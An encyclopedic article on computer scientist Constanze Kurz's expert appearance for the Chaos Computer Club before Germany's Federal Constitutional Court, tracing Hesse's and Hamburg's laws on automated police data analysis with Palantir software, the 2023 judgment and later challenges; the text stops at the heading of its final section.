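# Constanze Kurz as an expert on police data analysis before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court

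## The police software and the two laws, 2017 to 2022

Constanze Kurz is a German computer scientist and a volunteer spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a hackers' association. On 20 December 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest court on questions of fundamental rights, heard her as an expert on two state laws that let the police use software to link and search their stored data. The judgment that followed set conditions for such software throughout Germany, but the dispute continues. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, March 2026) presents the same court with objections to Hesse's rewritten law.

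Kurz holds a doctorate in computer science, writes non-fiction and has been on the writing team of netzpolitik.org, a German blog on digital policy, since 2015, according to re:publica's conference programme note *Always more Palantir laws* (2026). In court, Kurz was one of four "expert third parties", who contribute knowledge without being parties to the case, and the only one who did not hold public office. The others were the data protection commissioners of Hesse, Hamburg and the federal government, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023).

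The case concerned automated data analysis, also called data mining, which uses software to link police datasets and search them for connections between people, objects and events. Hesse's police had been doing this since 2017 with software from the American company Palantir. In 2018 the state's parliament gave the practice its own legal basis, section 25a of the police law (HSOG). Hamburg adopted a nearly identical provision in 2019, section 49 of its law on police data, but its police had never applied it.

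### Why Hesse bought the software

A committee of Hesse's parliament later investigated the purchase. Police officials told it that the terrorist attacks of 2015 and 2016 in Paris, Brussels, Würzburg, Ansbach and Berlin had exposed a weakness in how they evaluated information they already had (Hessischer Landtag, *Zwischenbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/3*, 2019). Police typically seized many phones, computers and memory sticks in a raid, and examining them for a single investigation could take weeks or months.

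In May 2016 Hesse's interior minister, Peter Beuth, travelled to the United States with a delegation that included members of four parliamentary groups. They visited Palantir and other technology companies, and Beuth suggested to the state's police chief that he find out whether such software would be useful. On 31 May 2017 Hesse awarded Palantir a contract for up to twelve months, directly and on grounds of special urgency. A long-term contract, initially for five years, followed on 14 December. The committee found no breach of procurement law, though its members from the Social Democrats, the Left and the Free Democrats filed dissenting reports. The police run the product, Gotham, under the name hessenDATA.

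The drafters of the 2018 law gave a broader reason than terrorism. They wrote that the police kept their information in many unconnected systems, each with its own permitted purposes, users, types of data and groups of people, and that important signs of danger and imminent crimes therefore stayed hidden. Their example was the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders across Germany, where problems with the flow of information had been exposed. This is a serious argument, but one of the obstacles they listed, the differing purposes for which the police may use each set of data, is a legal limit that protects the people in the files. A tool that overcomes the separation of the databases also puts pressure on this limit.

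Officials also cited cases in which the software had helped police. In October 2022, answering a parliamentary question from Felstehausen (2022) in *Nutzung hessenDATA durch Behörden und Dienststellen außerhalb der hessischen Polizei*, Beuth said that the platform had helped to prevent an Islamist attack by a 17-year-old from Eschwege. He said it had processed unstructured data fast enough for police to firm up their suspicion and obtain an arrest warrant. DW reported another case, described by a Hesse official, in which police arrested a suspected bomber of cash machines after hessenDATA showed that a certain car had been near several of the crime scenes. Both accounts come from the state that bought the software, and outsiders cannot judge from them how much police could have achieved with older methods.

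### How hessenDATA works

Palantir supplies only the software, and all the data on the platform comes from or through the police. Three databases automatically send it relevant data. POLAS, the police information system, holds law enforcement data. CRIME-ST holds "preventive" data, which the police keep for investigations they may have to conduct in future. ComVor, the case management system, has by far the most varied data of the three. Officers use it to record criminal complaints, investigation reports, traffic accidents and other matters, along with the people who reported something, saw something or were merely involved. The databases and the platform synchronise at regular intervals, which according to Beuth also ensures that the platform meets the deletion deadlines.

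Further material comes from investigations, including the contents of seized phones, the "telexes" that police stations across Hesse use to send each other information, and telecommunications traffic data, which records who contacted whom and when. Some traffic data comes from radio cell queries, in which the police ask a phone company which devices used a particular mast. One such query produces around 100,000 pieces of data, the federal data protection commissioner told the Federal Constitutional Court, and most of them concern people who happened to be nearby.

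Other sources are not connected automatically. Within the limits of the law, officers can request data from other German states, the federal government, foreign states and public or private bodies, and then load it for analysis. In individual cases they can also load data from phone taps or listening devices in homes. Data from social networks requires a court order. For security reasons, the police network has no direct internet access, so the platform cannot fetch any of this data online by itself. This slows the import of outside data but does not prevent it. Hesse said it used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

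David Frank, a police witness, demonstrated a search to the parliamentary committee. His example was a message that the federal police sent to all forces after the attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016. It listed about twenty phone numbers and a few Facebook accounts belonging to the attacker, Anis Amri, and asked whether anyone knew them. Previously, an analyst would have entered each item into each database in turn, but on the platform a single query covers all the connected sources. Frank then marked "Amri" in the message, the software looked up what it already held under that name, and Frank confirmed which person it was. This added the message to that person's record. A colleague who later searches for Amri's date of birth will find the message, although it gives only his surname. In this process the officer identifies the person, and the software stores that identification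 and shows it to everyone who searches afterwards, even if it is mistaken.

A hypothetical example shows how this can affect somebody else. A woman in Kassel sees a car hit a van. A police officer enters her name, address and phone number in ComVor as a witness, and the next synchronisation copies them to the platform with the rest of the accident file. Half a year later, investigators in Frankfurt are looking for a gang that blows up cash machines. They search for a car seen near two of the sites, and it is the car from the accident. The platform shows the owner, the accident and the people on file with it, so the witness appears one step away from a suspect vehicle. A careful investigator will read the accident report and move on, but one in a hurry may run further checks on her only because she once helped the police. By Hesse's account, the same kind of link led to the real cash machine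 suspect. GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse* calls such a person "by-catch", and the organisation warns that a shared address or football club can be enough for the software to connect people.

Whether a particular officer would see the witness depends on access rights. The platform is accessible from any police workstation in Hesse, but only specially trained staff, most of them criminal investigators, may use the data. The system groups them by unit, and each group has different rights. At the hearing the interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access and that the police used the platform in around 14,000 cases a year, 2,000 to avert a danger and 12,000 to prevent crimes they expected.

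Beuth listed further safeguards in his reply to Felstehausen. The servers were in the state's own high-security data centres, the system logged every access, and an outside specialist had tested its security. No authority outside Hesse could use the platform itself, though in 2020 the Federal Criminal Police Office received a closed-off copy of the software with a fixed set of data for one case. These precautions guarded against intruders and leaks, but the complainants were worried about how much the authorised users were allowed to do.

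### What the two laws allowed

The official English version of the judgment leaves out the text of the two provisions. It stands in the full German version, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), Bundesverfassungsgericht being the court's German name. Under the 2018 version of section 25a the police could analyse stored personal data automatically "in justified individual cases" and on either of two grounds:

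- to prevent crimes on a list in the Code of Criminal Procedure, the same list of serious offences for which the police may tap phones;
- to avert a danger to the existence or security of the federation or a state, to a person's life, limb or freedom, or to property of substantial value that the public has an interest in preserving. Hesse added environmental damage of equal weight.

The police can act to avert a danger only once one exists, but they can act to prevent listed crimes earlier, when they only expect that something will happen. The 2018 law did not specify how firm that expectation had to be. For most of the 14,000 uses, the police relied on this second, less strict ground.

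Both laws allowed an analysis to establish relationships between people, groups, institutions, organisations and objects, discard insignificant information, match new findings to known facts, and evaluate the data statistically. Neither named the databases that the police could include or the methods they could use. The head of the authority had to order the installation of the system and any major change to it, after consulting the data protection commissioner. Hesse's police had issued five such orders by June 2019, each for a whole field of crime. They issued no more, and were still running the platform under those five when the case came to court.

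Hamburg made a few changes to the model. Section 49 covered only data in "police filing systems", and after an extensive expert consultation the legislators replaced *Datenanalyse* (data analysis) with *Datenauswertung*, which the court's translators render as "data interpretation", to make clear that no self-learning software would make its own judgments. The city's interior senator said that Hamburg was not planning any predictive policing, which uses software to assess where crime will occur or how dangerous a person is. The senator described the aim as a wider search of existing records, of the kind detectives used to do by hand. Hamburg had not tried to build a platform like Hesse's.

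Such laws affect informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's own personal data. The state may interfere with this right only on the basis of a law that is proportionate to its aim. The police therefore need a separate legal justification to use data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for, a rule known as purpose limitation. The court had worked out the details in an earlier judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office. An authority may go on using its data for the same task and to protect the same interests, even as a mere lead. Data may be used for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow the police to collect it afresh for that purpose by comparably intrusive means, and if it offers a specific basis for further investigation. Recordings from bugged homes and material from secretly searched computers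 have stronger protection, since each new use requires a danger of the kind that justified the original surveillance.

In the constructed example, the witness gave her number so that the police could deal with an accident. Looking for a gang is a new purpose, and somebody would have to check whether it justifies using her entry. This check is feasible for a single file but much harder on a platform that merges several databases. In Hesse it was also unclear whether the police had to make the check, because another section of the police law appeared to exempt case management data from the rule. Hesse's data protection commissioner read that section the same way in his written statement.

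### The complaints of 2019 and 2020

Five people filed a constitutional complaint against Hesse's law on 2 July 2019. According to the Humanistische Union's *Mündliche Verhandlung in Karlsruhe* (2022), they were the Frankfurt lawyer Seda Basay-Yildiz, the teacher Silvia Gingold, the internet network operator Klaus Landefeld, and Franz-Josef Hanke and Tronje Döhmer, both regional officers of the Humanistische Union, a civil rights association. The domestic intelligence service had watched Gingold since her youth because of her anti-fascist activities. Six people filed a complaint against Hamburg's law on 20 November 2020. They included the defence lawyer Britta Eder, an activist and several journalists, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

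The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties organisation in Berlin, coordinated both cases. It brought in partners for each, including a computer scientists' forum in Hesse and the journalists' union in Hamburg. Law professors represented the complainants.

The two complaints made largely the same case. The complainants argued that automated analysis differs in kind from ordinary reuse of a file, because it can generate new knowledge and build profiles of a person's character and social life. They said the laws set no limit on the data or the methods, which left room for complex algorithms and learning systems. Case management data would also draw in large numbers of people who had given the police no reason to look into them. The complainants therefore wanted the same threshold as for other deep covert surveillance, an identifiable danger, which requires specific facts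 that point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to particular people's involvement. They argued that the laws' list of crimes could not replace this threshold, because some of the offences involve only preparation and others are not grave enough. They also objected that the laws did not require the police to notify the people affected, and thought that a judge should approve each analysis or that the data protection authority should at least have stronger powers. The Hamburg complainants also wanted an independent body to test such systems before and throughout their use.

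Both governments replied that the complainants exaggerated. Hesse's state chancellery said the platform was a faster way of handling data that the police already held lawfully and was not intended to create comprehensive personality profiles. It also maintained that "justified individual cases" required factual signs of a possible crime. Hamburg went further and compared automated access to an officer looking into a file. Whether the software did more than that was central to the case, because German constitutional law ties the conditions for a measure to how severely it interferes with a right. The ordinary rules on reusing data suffice if the software only speeds up what officers have always done, but not if it produces knowledge that no officer could have put together by hand.

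The data protection commissioners, who knew the systems from their supervisory work, mostly sided with the complainants. Hesse's commissioner told the Bundesverfassungsgericht that the 2018 version of section 25a was unconstitutional. He reported that in practice the police used hessenDATA in overarching projects on whole fields of crime, rather than tying its use to a specific set of facts in a single investigation. His account weakened Hesse's defence, which relied heavily on the words "individual cases". The federal commissioner pointed out that neither law excluded artificial intelligence.

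The complaints originally also covered other matters, including police spyware and new powers for the domestic intelligence services. Singelnstein (2022), the Frankfurt law professor who represented the complainants against Hesse, withdrew several of these points in a letter of 23 September 2022 and maintained the rest. On 8 November the court separated the remaining side issues, leaving only section 25a in its 2018 version and Hamburg's section 49 for the hearing six weeks later.

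## The hearing and the judgment, December 2022 to February 2023

Eight judges of the court's First Senate heard the case in Karlsruhe on 20 December 2022. The complainants and the two state governments argued it. Kurz and the three data protection commissioners spoke as expert third parties under section 27a of the court's governing statute. Kurz appeared for the CCC rather than in her own name. The judges summarised the commissioners' written statements at length but listed none from the CCC, so Kurz apparently contributed only orally.

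There is no public record of what Kurz told the judges. The official English translation omits whole passages of the judgment, but even in the complete German text her name appears only once, in the list of speakers. The judges credited several facts to the commissioners but none to Kurz or the CCC. On the technical risks of such software, they cited legal scholars, a ruling of the European Court of Justice and a paper by the German parliament's research service. No press account of her testimony has come to light either. Her testimony may have influenced how the judges understood the software, but this cannot be determined from the published record. The opinion that Kurz and colleagues wrote in 2026 is no substitute for her testimony, because it deals with a later version of Hesse's law.

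### What came out at the hearing

The judges asked many detailed questions, which GFF took as a sign that the court was critical of the laws' vague wording, according to *German Constitutional Court hears case on automated data analysis by the police*, an article for the newspaper nd. Several answers showed how little the police could tell about the data on their own platform.

Both states' laws required the police to label personal data so that officers could later see which restrictions applied to it, but the laws also contained broad exemptions. Everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling any data at the time and could not do so in Hesse's case management system.

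This undermined an important part of Hesse's defence. The interior ministry said that telecommunications traffic data, and data from other especially serious intrusions, went into an analysis only when the police were averting a danger, and never when they were trying to prevent crimes they expected. Hesse's data protection commissioner said that data from the last two years of radio cell queries was available, and the federal commissioner said that a single query yields around 100,000 pieces of data. But the case management system feeds the platform automatically, so if an officer copies a sentence from a tapped phone call into a report there, the sentence arrives on the platform without any sign of where it came from. The judges did not learn how the police could filter out such material before an analysis.

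They also asked about purpose limitation. The ministry and Hesse's commissioner now agreed that the rule covered case management data, although the commissioner had assumed the opposite in his written statement. They then asked how the police made sure that each item offered a specific basis for further investigation, as the rule requires. The ministry replied that from a criminological point of view one could never rule out that an item might matter. It added that the police regarded no one in this system as "uninvolved", since having an entry made a person involved.

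This answer seems to have helped the complainants a great deal. On this view, the woman in Kassel who reported a car accident is a potential lead in any later investigation, and a rule meant to keep her out of it has no effect. Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, who was not among the experts in court, told nd that almost the entire population is in the police databases in some context.

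The ministry defended the words "justified individual cases" more successfully. It said that the police always started from a listed crime, either already committed or suspected on the basis of facts, and then considered whether similar crimes would follow. The judges accepted that this would narrow the use of the law, mainly to crimes that offenders tend to commit in series. But they also heard that the police had marked out whole fields of crime in which they expected further offences every time, which turns the forecast into a formality. The police also assumed that all the data on the platform was suitable for every analysis. Hesse had not published its practice, so the judges could not examine it more closely.

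### The court's test

The judges agreed with the governments on some points. They wrote that preventing serious crime more effectively is a legitimate aim, and that automated analysis is a suitable and necessary means to it, because no gentler method would produce the same information equally well. The police have always combined what they know from different sources. The judges still had to decide whether the analysis was proportionate in the strict sense, meaning whether its benefit justifies such a severe intrusion.

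The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished two effects on the people in the files. Using their data again interferes with informational self-determination, and the severity depends on how the police first obtained the data. Purpose limitation addresses this effect. The analysis can also be an interference in its own right, because it can produce knowledge that was not in any single file. The judges explained that purpose limitation may not be enough here because it dates from a time when officers read and linked files by hand and could find out only as much as their workload allowed. The software is meant to overcome this limit. With enough data and the right methods, the police can compile profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search would yield.

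The court thereby rejected Hamburg's comparison with an officer looking into a file, but it did not treat every automated search as a serious intrusion. The severity depends mainly on which data and methods the law allows. It rises if the police can include large numbers of people who gave them no cause to do so, or if the platform is connected to the internet. It falls if, for instance, the law excludes biometric data or requires officers to add files by hand for each analysis. The judges also counted in the police's favour that the software compares data within seconds and that nothing further happens to people whose data produces no match.

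The conditions follow from the severity:

| What the law permits | What it must require |
|---|---|
| Serious interference, such as detailed profiles or a higher risk that uninvolved people become targets | An identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests |
| Less serious interference | Either an identifiable danger to interests of at least considerable weight, or a lower threshold where particularly weighty interests are at stake |
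| No deeper insight into people's lives than officers could realistically gain without automation, or only the identification of dangerous or endangered places | Purpose limitation may be enough |

The particularly weighty interests are life, limb, liberty, and the existence or security of the federation or a state. Valuable property counts only if the term is read narrowly, to mean things such as essential infrastructure. For an identifiable danger, the facts must point to an event within a foreseeable time, and the police must know enough about the people involved to aim the measure at them and largely confine it to them. The police need not be able to predict exactly how the harm will occur, but general experience of how criminals behave is not enough.

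A parliament may let its police analyse data before such a danger exists, but only if it substantially reduces the severity of the interference through clear limits. It must lay down the essential ones itself:

- The law must settle which datasets the police may include and how far this may happen automatically. If it does not list them all, published regulations must do so.
- It must exclude data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers. Data from other serious intrusions may be used only where it offers a specific lead on an impending danger to comparably weighty interests.
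- The police must label or separate such data before the analysis. Until they can do this reliably in practice, they may not use the power to prevent expected crimes at all.
- Unless the data is very limited from the start, only certain qualified officers may have access.
- The law must expressly exclude self-learning systems and limit how many steps the software can take without human involvement.

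Parliament can leave technical details to the administration, which then has to publish its rules. The judges reasoned that people rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so they rarely go to court, and judges get little chance to clarify a vague law case by case. Published rules at least give the data protection commissioners a standard for checking the police.

### Open searches, danger scores and self-learning systems

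An investigator who enters the registration number of a car seen near two bombed cash machines starts from the facts of a case. If she instead asks the software to look through all the records for anything unusual, it might pick out forty people who often drive between small towns at night and had no known connection to a crime. The court calls this an "open" search and regards it as more serious because the search itself creates the grounds for suspicion. Such a search of large amounts of personal data is unconstitutional if the police have no specific reason for it and the law does not restrict the method. A law that permits searches for statistical patterns in large datasets must also ensure that the data is good enough and that its selection does not lead to discrimination.

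Sebastian Golla, who represented the Hamburg complainants, told nd that such software practically invites officers to play around and look for connections. The journalist Sebastian Friedrich, who researches the far right and sometimes goes to its events undercover, said he feared that an automated analysis would make him look like part of the scene.

The seriousness of the interference also depends on the type of result. If the software only shows that two records match, an officer still has to decide what the match means. The interference is particularly serious if the software evaluates people, above all if it rates how dangerous they are. This is what the judges meant by "predictive policing". They treated software that only identifies dangerous places much more leniently. DW reported that week that experts disagreed over whether hessenDATA was predictive policing. The court did not have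 to decide, because both laws were broad enough to permit danger ratings, whether or not any police force produced them.

Self-learning systems can refine officers' search patterns or create new ones, then combine them in later stages of the analysis. They may move so far from their original programming that people can no longer work out how the system reached a result. Errors about a person then become hard to find and correct, and the state may lose control of the technology. The judges also warned of discriminatory algorithms. If the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, they added, outsiders might manipulate it or gain access to the data unnoticed. They did not mention Palantir in this passage, but the concern plainly applies to a platform like Hesse's.

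The court did not impose a general ban on AI in police work. It would allow self-learning systems with special procedural safeguards, and it required their express exclusion only from laws that let the police act before there is an identifiable danger. The judges pointed out that a program with fixed rules can also be too complex for its users to follow, and that lawmakers who permit complex matching must provide protection even if the software does not learn.

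### Why the wording of the laws counted

Both governments said their police did much less than the complainants feared. The judges largely believed them, noting that Hesse's police had not used the law's most far-reaching possibilities and could not have exploited the law fully with the available technology. This did not change the outcome, because the court measures the severity of an interference by what a law permits, including anything that becomes possible only with later technology.

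Hamburg had at least tried to write its restraint into the law by changing *Datenanalyse* to *Datenauswertung*. The judges saw no significant difference between the two words and observed that section 49 still listed aims that would require data mining.

Hesse's restraint in using the law rested on an unpublished practice, which the police could have changed without asking parliament. This is a reason to judge the law by all the uses it permits, even those that nobody intends. The judges suggested that if Hesse wrote a narrower law, the police's practice of working from a past crime and looking for signs of similar ones could be a starting point for a valid threshold.

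The governments had a stronger legal argument in the court's earlier decisions, which had accepted the requirement of an "individual case" as a sufficient limit on security powers. The judges replied that those powers were less intrusive or had other conditions attached. They compared the two state laws with a provision on the federal counter-terrorism database that the court had previously upheld. That provision also refers to individual cases, but it requires facts suggesting that someone is going to commit a terrorist offence. The Hesse and Hamburg laws had no comparable requirement, and their list of crimes included acts of preparation, which can be punishable before anyone is in danger.

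### The orders of 16 February 2023

The court declared void Hamburg's power to analyse data to prevent expected crimes. It found the same power in the 2018 version of Hesse's section 25a incompatible with the constitution, but let the police keep using it until a new law came into force or 30 September 2023 at the latest. The judges treated the states differently because Hesse's police relied on the power regularly, whereas Hamburg had shown no intention of using it soon.

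During the transition, Hesse's police could analyze data only if specific facts supported a suspicion that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime, from a different list in the Code of Criminal Procedure. The circumstances also had to suggest that similar crimes would follow and would endanger people's life or limb, or the existence or security of the federation or a state. For each analysis, officers had to explain in writing why these conditions applied and why the data they used was suitable. They could not include information from phone taps, traffic data queries, bugged homes, secret computer searches, lengthy observation, undercover investigators or informants, or from comparably serious intrusions.

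The judges had based these conditions on the practice the ministry described at the hearing. The conditions did not expressly require an identifiable danger, and the court stressed that they did not predetermine the new law.

The power to analyse data to avert an existing danger remained in force in both states, but the court had not approved it. The court had found the complaints inadmissible on everything except the threshold for preventing expected crimes, and each state had to pay only two thirds of its opponents' expenses. By the ministry's figures, the police had relied on the rejected power in about 86 per cent of cases, so the judgment affected most of their use of hessenDATA.

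The court did not rule on whether the laws protected sufficiently important interests, complied with purpose limitation, or provided enough transparency and oversight. It also did not determine which safeguards against the risks of AI they should have contained. According to the full German text, the complainants had mostly said too little about what the constitution required. They should also have explained why the protections they wanted were not already in the states' other police and data protection laws. The judges also expressly left open whether a law that does require an identifiable danger must limit the data and methods as well.

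### First reactions

The detectives' union BDK took the judgment as confirmation that the police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crimes. That is correct, but the court had just rejected both laws before it that allowed such use. GFF repeated its criticism that Palantir's software used innocent people's data to form suspicions, and that it could make errors and expose people to discrimination by the police (More and Knapp, 2023, *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says*, Reuters).

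Palantir's head of strategy in Europe, Jan Hiesserich, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the company supplied only the software and that its customers alone decided, within the law, which data was relevant. His statement answers the objection about data but not the one about methods of analysis, which the judges had also found too loosely regulated and which depend partly on what the software can do.

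## New police laws and new complaints, 2023 to 2026

Hesse's new version of section 25a, dated 29 June 2023, came into force on 12 July, more than two months before the court's deadline, and allowed hessenDATA to stay in use. GFF challenged this version too, on 21 June 2024. The complaint, Singelnstein's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2024), quotes a legal commentary by Michael Bäuerle, a professor at Hesse's college for police and public administration, who called the changes a "wordy sham restriction". That description is harsh, since some of the new limits are real, but parliament left many of the important details to administrative regulations.

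### What Hesse changed in 2023

Under the 2023 version the police merge their data on a platform and can then link, prepare and evaluate it. They need one of three grounds for an analysis:

- a danger that already exists;
- an identifiable danger of crimes "of considerable significance", which another section of the police law defines in a long list;
- the prevention of serious or particularly serious crimes at an earlier stage.

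The second ground was new. Like the third, it can pass the court's 2023 test only if the law has already made the interference less severe, so whether these two grounds are constitutional depends largely on how far the rest of section 25a restricts the data and the methods. Singelnstein also objects that some of the crimes are only preparation for something worse, so police can start an analysis long before anyone is at risk. The court had criticised the old list of crimes for the same reason.

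Unlike the 2018 version, the new one lists the permitted datasets: case management data, investigation files, the police information systems, traffic data, telecommunications data, the contents of seized items and the messages that police forces exchange. The platform must have no connection to the internet, but officers may add material from the internet by hand. The list addresses the court's demand that the law specify which datasets the police may use, but it hardly narrows them, because it covers most of what hessenDATA already contained and sets no upper limit on the amount of data.

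The exclusions limit analysis more. Data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers may not enter any analysis, as the court required. Traffic data is excluded only on the third ground, so analyses on the other two can still include the results of radio cell queries, which mostly concern bystanders.

The law also excludes case management data about "uninvolved" people, which should protect the witness in Kassel who reported a car accident. But at the 2022 hearing the interior ministry maintained that nobody with an entry in the system was uninvolved. GFF objects in *Hesse pushes the boundaries of big data analysis* that case management systems are not designed to separate people who gave the police cause to act from those who did not. It warns that even someone who asks the police what they have stored about her may later turn up in an analysis.

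The new access rules require officers to give reasons for an analysis, and the system logs their access. Parliament otherwise set two principles: fewer users may see more of the data, and a more serious occasion permits a more complex analysis. Administrative regulations determine who receives which access, how the police categorise and label the data, and what a written justification must contain.

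The court had allowed parliament to leave technical and organisational details to published regulations. Singelnstein argues that Hesse has stretched this permission too far and that parliament must make the essential decisions itself. His argument is convincing at least for the labels, which are more than a technical detail because they determine whether the Kassel witness counts as uninvolved, and so whether the software may use her entry.

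Outside checks remain weak. The police must still consult the state's data protection commissioner before major changes to the system. The police authority's own data protection officer may now carry out spot checks, but has no duty to do so.

### The AI amendment of December 2024

The 2023 version set one clear limit on methods. A person had to start each analysis by hand, and the software then had to follow fixed rules in a sequence of steps that people had defined. Hesse removed the requirement for fixed rules and human-defined steps after less than eighteen months.

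The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats proposed the AI amendment on 5 December 2024, late in the passage of a larger security bill. The interior committee had already heard its experts, including Bäuerle and the data protection commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, on 12 November (Hessischer Landtag, 2024), so they could not discuss the amendment at the hearing. The state premier signed the law on 13 December.

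In the Hessischer Landtag's *Änderungsantrag* (2024), the two parties wrote that technical progress made the change necessary for efficient police work and that their coalition agreement had promised to expand hessenDATA with AI. They said AI systems could merge different data formats faster, identify networks of offenders, find leads in unstructured data and simplify complex analyses. A person would still have to start each analysis, and the EU's AI Act would set the limits. The parties did not explain how the change was consistent with the 2023 judgment.

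This omission is serious because the court had required an express ban on self-learning systems in any law that lets the police act before there is an identifiable danger, as the third ground does. The judges had also wanted a limit on how many steps the software takes without human involvement, and a rule that a person must start the software does not provide one.

Hesse could reply that AI need not be self-learning in the court's sense, since a finished model can run for years without learning. The same amendment permits AI in video surveillance, and the parties wrote that those models are static and do not learn from police data. They gave no such assurance for hessenDATA, and section 25a does not require it.

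In return, the amended law, published in the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Hessen as *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Inneren Sicherheit in Hessen* (2024), excludes telecommunications data and traffic data from analyses on the third ground. It also requires the police to ensure that discriminatory algorithms are neither developed nor used. In their explanation, the parties wrote that an independent body would take part in this, but the law mentions only the police.

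### The second complaint against Hesse

The complainants in case 1 BvR 1557/24 are six activists, journalists and lawyers, including Seda Başay-Yıldız and Franz-Josef Hanke, who had already challenged the 2018 version. They invoke informational self-determination, the secrecy of telecommunications and the right to effective protection by the courts.

The complaint addresses the points that the court left open in 2023 much more thoroughly than the first one did. The judges said then that the complainants had not explained why other laws failed to provide the protection they wanted. Singelnstein addresses this directly and devotes separate chapters to purpose limitation, discrimination, errors and oversight. He challenges the thresholds of the second and third grounds, but criticizes the oversight of all three. He also asks the court to clarify how much a parliament may leave to regulations,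 because other states were going to write similar laws.

Hesse's defence can be pieced together mostly from its parliamentary papers. The state maintains that hessenDATA is not meant for predictions, and it can point out that the 2023 version follows the court's suggestions on named datasets, excluded data, different thresholds and published regulations. The AI amendment weakens this defence because it removed one of the restraints that would have supported it.

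The complaint challenges the June 2023 version of the law, so it could not mention an amendment made six months later. But one chapter already argued that section 25a failed to exclude AI, and the amendment strengthened this objection without raising a wholly new one. GFF's public list of documents on the case includes the original complaint but no supplement about the change. Kurz and colleagues brought the amendment before the court in their opinion of 27 March 2026, which treats it as part of the law under review. However, a third party's opinion cannot extend a complaint, and the judges have not yet said whether they will rule on the amended wording.

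On 28 May 2025, the Greens' parliamentary group in Hesse asked the state's constitutional court to review the police law. Kalscheuer and Harding's *Normenkontrollantrag* (2025), the group's application, challenges several provisions, including section 25a as amended in December 2024. This is a separate case under the state constitution, and no ruling is known.

### About 60 searches a day

On 19 June 2025 the public broadcasters NDR and WDR reported on police use of Palantir's software. Kurz and colleagues cite the broadcasters' finding that Hesse's police use hessenDATA about 15,000 times a year, or roughly 60 times per working day. The ministry's figure in 2022 was around 14,000, so the judgment and the new law do not seem to have reduced use of the platform, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The total also does not measure how many searches met the legal conditions.

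More importantly for the court, the broadcasters also reported that after the judgment Hesse restricted what the platform's roughly 2,000 users can see, without reducing the amount of data on it. The software hides certain hits from users but still processes the data behind them.

If the Kassel witness is now among the hidden hits, the investigator in Frankfurt no longer sees her name. This helps her, because nobody will run further checks on her. Hesse could add that the judges regarded an analysis as less serious for people whose data produces no match. But the software may still use her entry to link the car to other people. The law is supposed to keep data about uninvolved people out of the analysis, and hiding the result does not do that.

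The police reply on record is about whether they could do without Palantir. The chief digital officer of Hesse's police told the broadcasters that a "large capability gap" would open up without the company's help. Dirk Peglow, who chairs the detectives' union BDK, told NDR that Palantir's was currently the only system that worked, according to the union's *Verkanntes Werkzeug oder digitales Risiko?* (2025). Both may be right about the market, but neither remark explains why the software has to process data that officers are not allowed to see.

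### Bavaria and the CCC's two roles

Bavaria's police also use a version of Gotham, under the name VeRA. On 23 July 2025 GFF filed a constitutional complaint, Moini's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2025), against Article 61a of the state's police law, which permits this use. The eight complainants include a defence lawyer, activists and members of a support group for football fans in Fürth. They object that the police may use the software before there is any danger, without clear limits on the methods or protection against errors and discrimination. GFF's *Black box Palantir* adds that Bavaria's police ran the software for at least a year before a law permitted it.

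Bavaria has used its system, VeRA, far less than Hesse has used its own. Bavarian police used VeRA almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, according to heise online's *Palantir*. DW reported that one of these cases was the attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich. More than twenty had nothing to do with the grave threats that politicians usually cite, and some of those concerned property crime. Under the court's approach, infrequent use does not make the law constitutional if its wording permits much more.

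The CCC supports this complaint. GFF writes in one place that it filed the complaint "together with" the CCC, but its later overview of the cases describes the CCC's role as support. When GFF filed the complaint, Kurz publicly criticised the Bavarian system, as quoted in heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*. She argued that VeRA links data that the police collected for very different purposes and affects an enormous number of people. She also objected that the software is deliberately opaque and will make the police dependent on Palantir for years.

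So the CCC gave the court an opinion on Hesse's law while it was backing a complaint against Bavaria's in the same court. Kurz has also given joint talks with Franziska Görlitz, a GFF lawyer, at the CCC's annual congress and at re:publica. This does not break any rule, because section 27a lets the constitutional judges hear anyone with relevant knowledge, including organisations that want a particular outcome. Court-appointed experts in ordinary German courts must be impartial. The CCC is not a party to the Hesse case.

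It has a stake in the result, since a judgment against Hesse would probably help the complainants in Bavaria. The judges therefore have good reason to treat Kurz as an informed opponent of these laws and to check her claims against what the police and the data protection commissioners say. Any computer scientist can assess her general points about software, but her claims about hessenDATA itself, for which she has to rely largely on press reports and Palantir's advertising, are harder to verify.

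### Where the cases stand

In October 2022, before the ruling on Hesse and Hamburg, GFF challenged section 23(6) of North Rhine-Westphalia's police law, which allowed the police to merge and analyse data automatically (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2022). The state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint, according to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*.

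GFF does not mention any reasons, and the court need not give any when it declines a complaint. The court most likely declined this one because it concerned wording that was no longer in force. The refusal does not mean that the judges approved the new law, under which the police may continue to use Gotham. Netzpolitik.org reported that the state's data protection commissioner doubts that the law is constitutional.

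The cases against Hesse and Bavaria are still pending. In the Hesse case, the court has served the complaint on the other parties so the state can respond. The court turns down many complaints without taking this step, so the judges probably consider the case worth examining, but this step is little help in predicting their decision. netzpolitik.org's headlines on automated data analysis, which run to at least July 2026, mention no hearing or ruling in either case. Saxony's parliament has since expanded its police law. Saxony-Anhalt's parliament has voted on a police law that would allow automated analysis across police databases, although experts warned that the court would probably strike down its rules.

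## Kurz's written opinion to the court, March 2026

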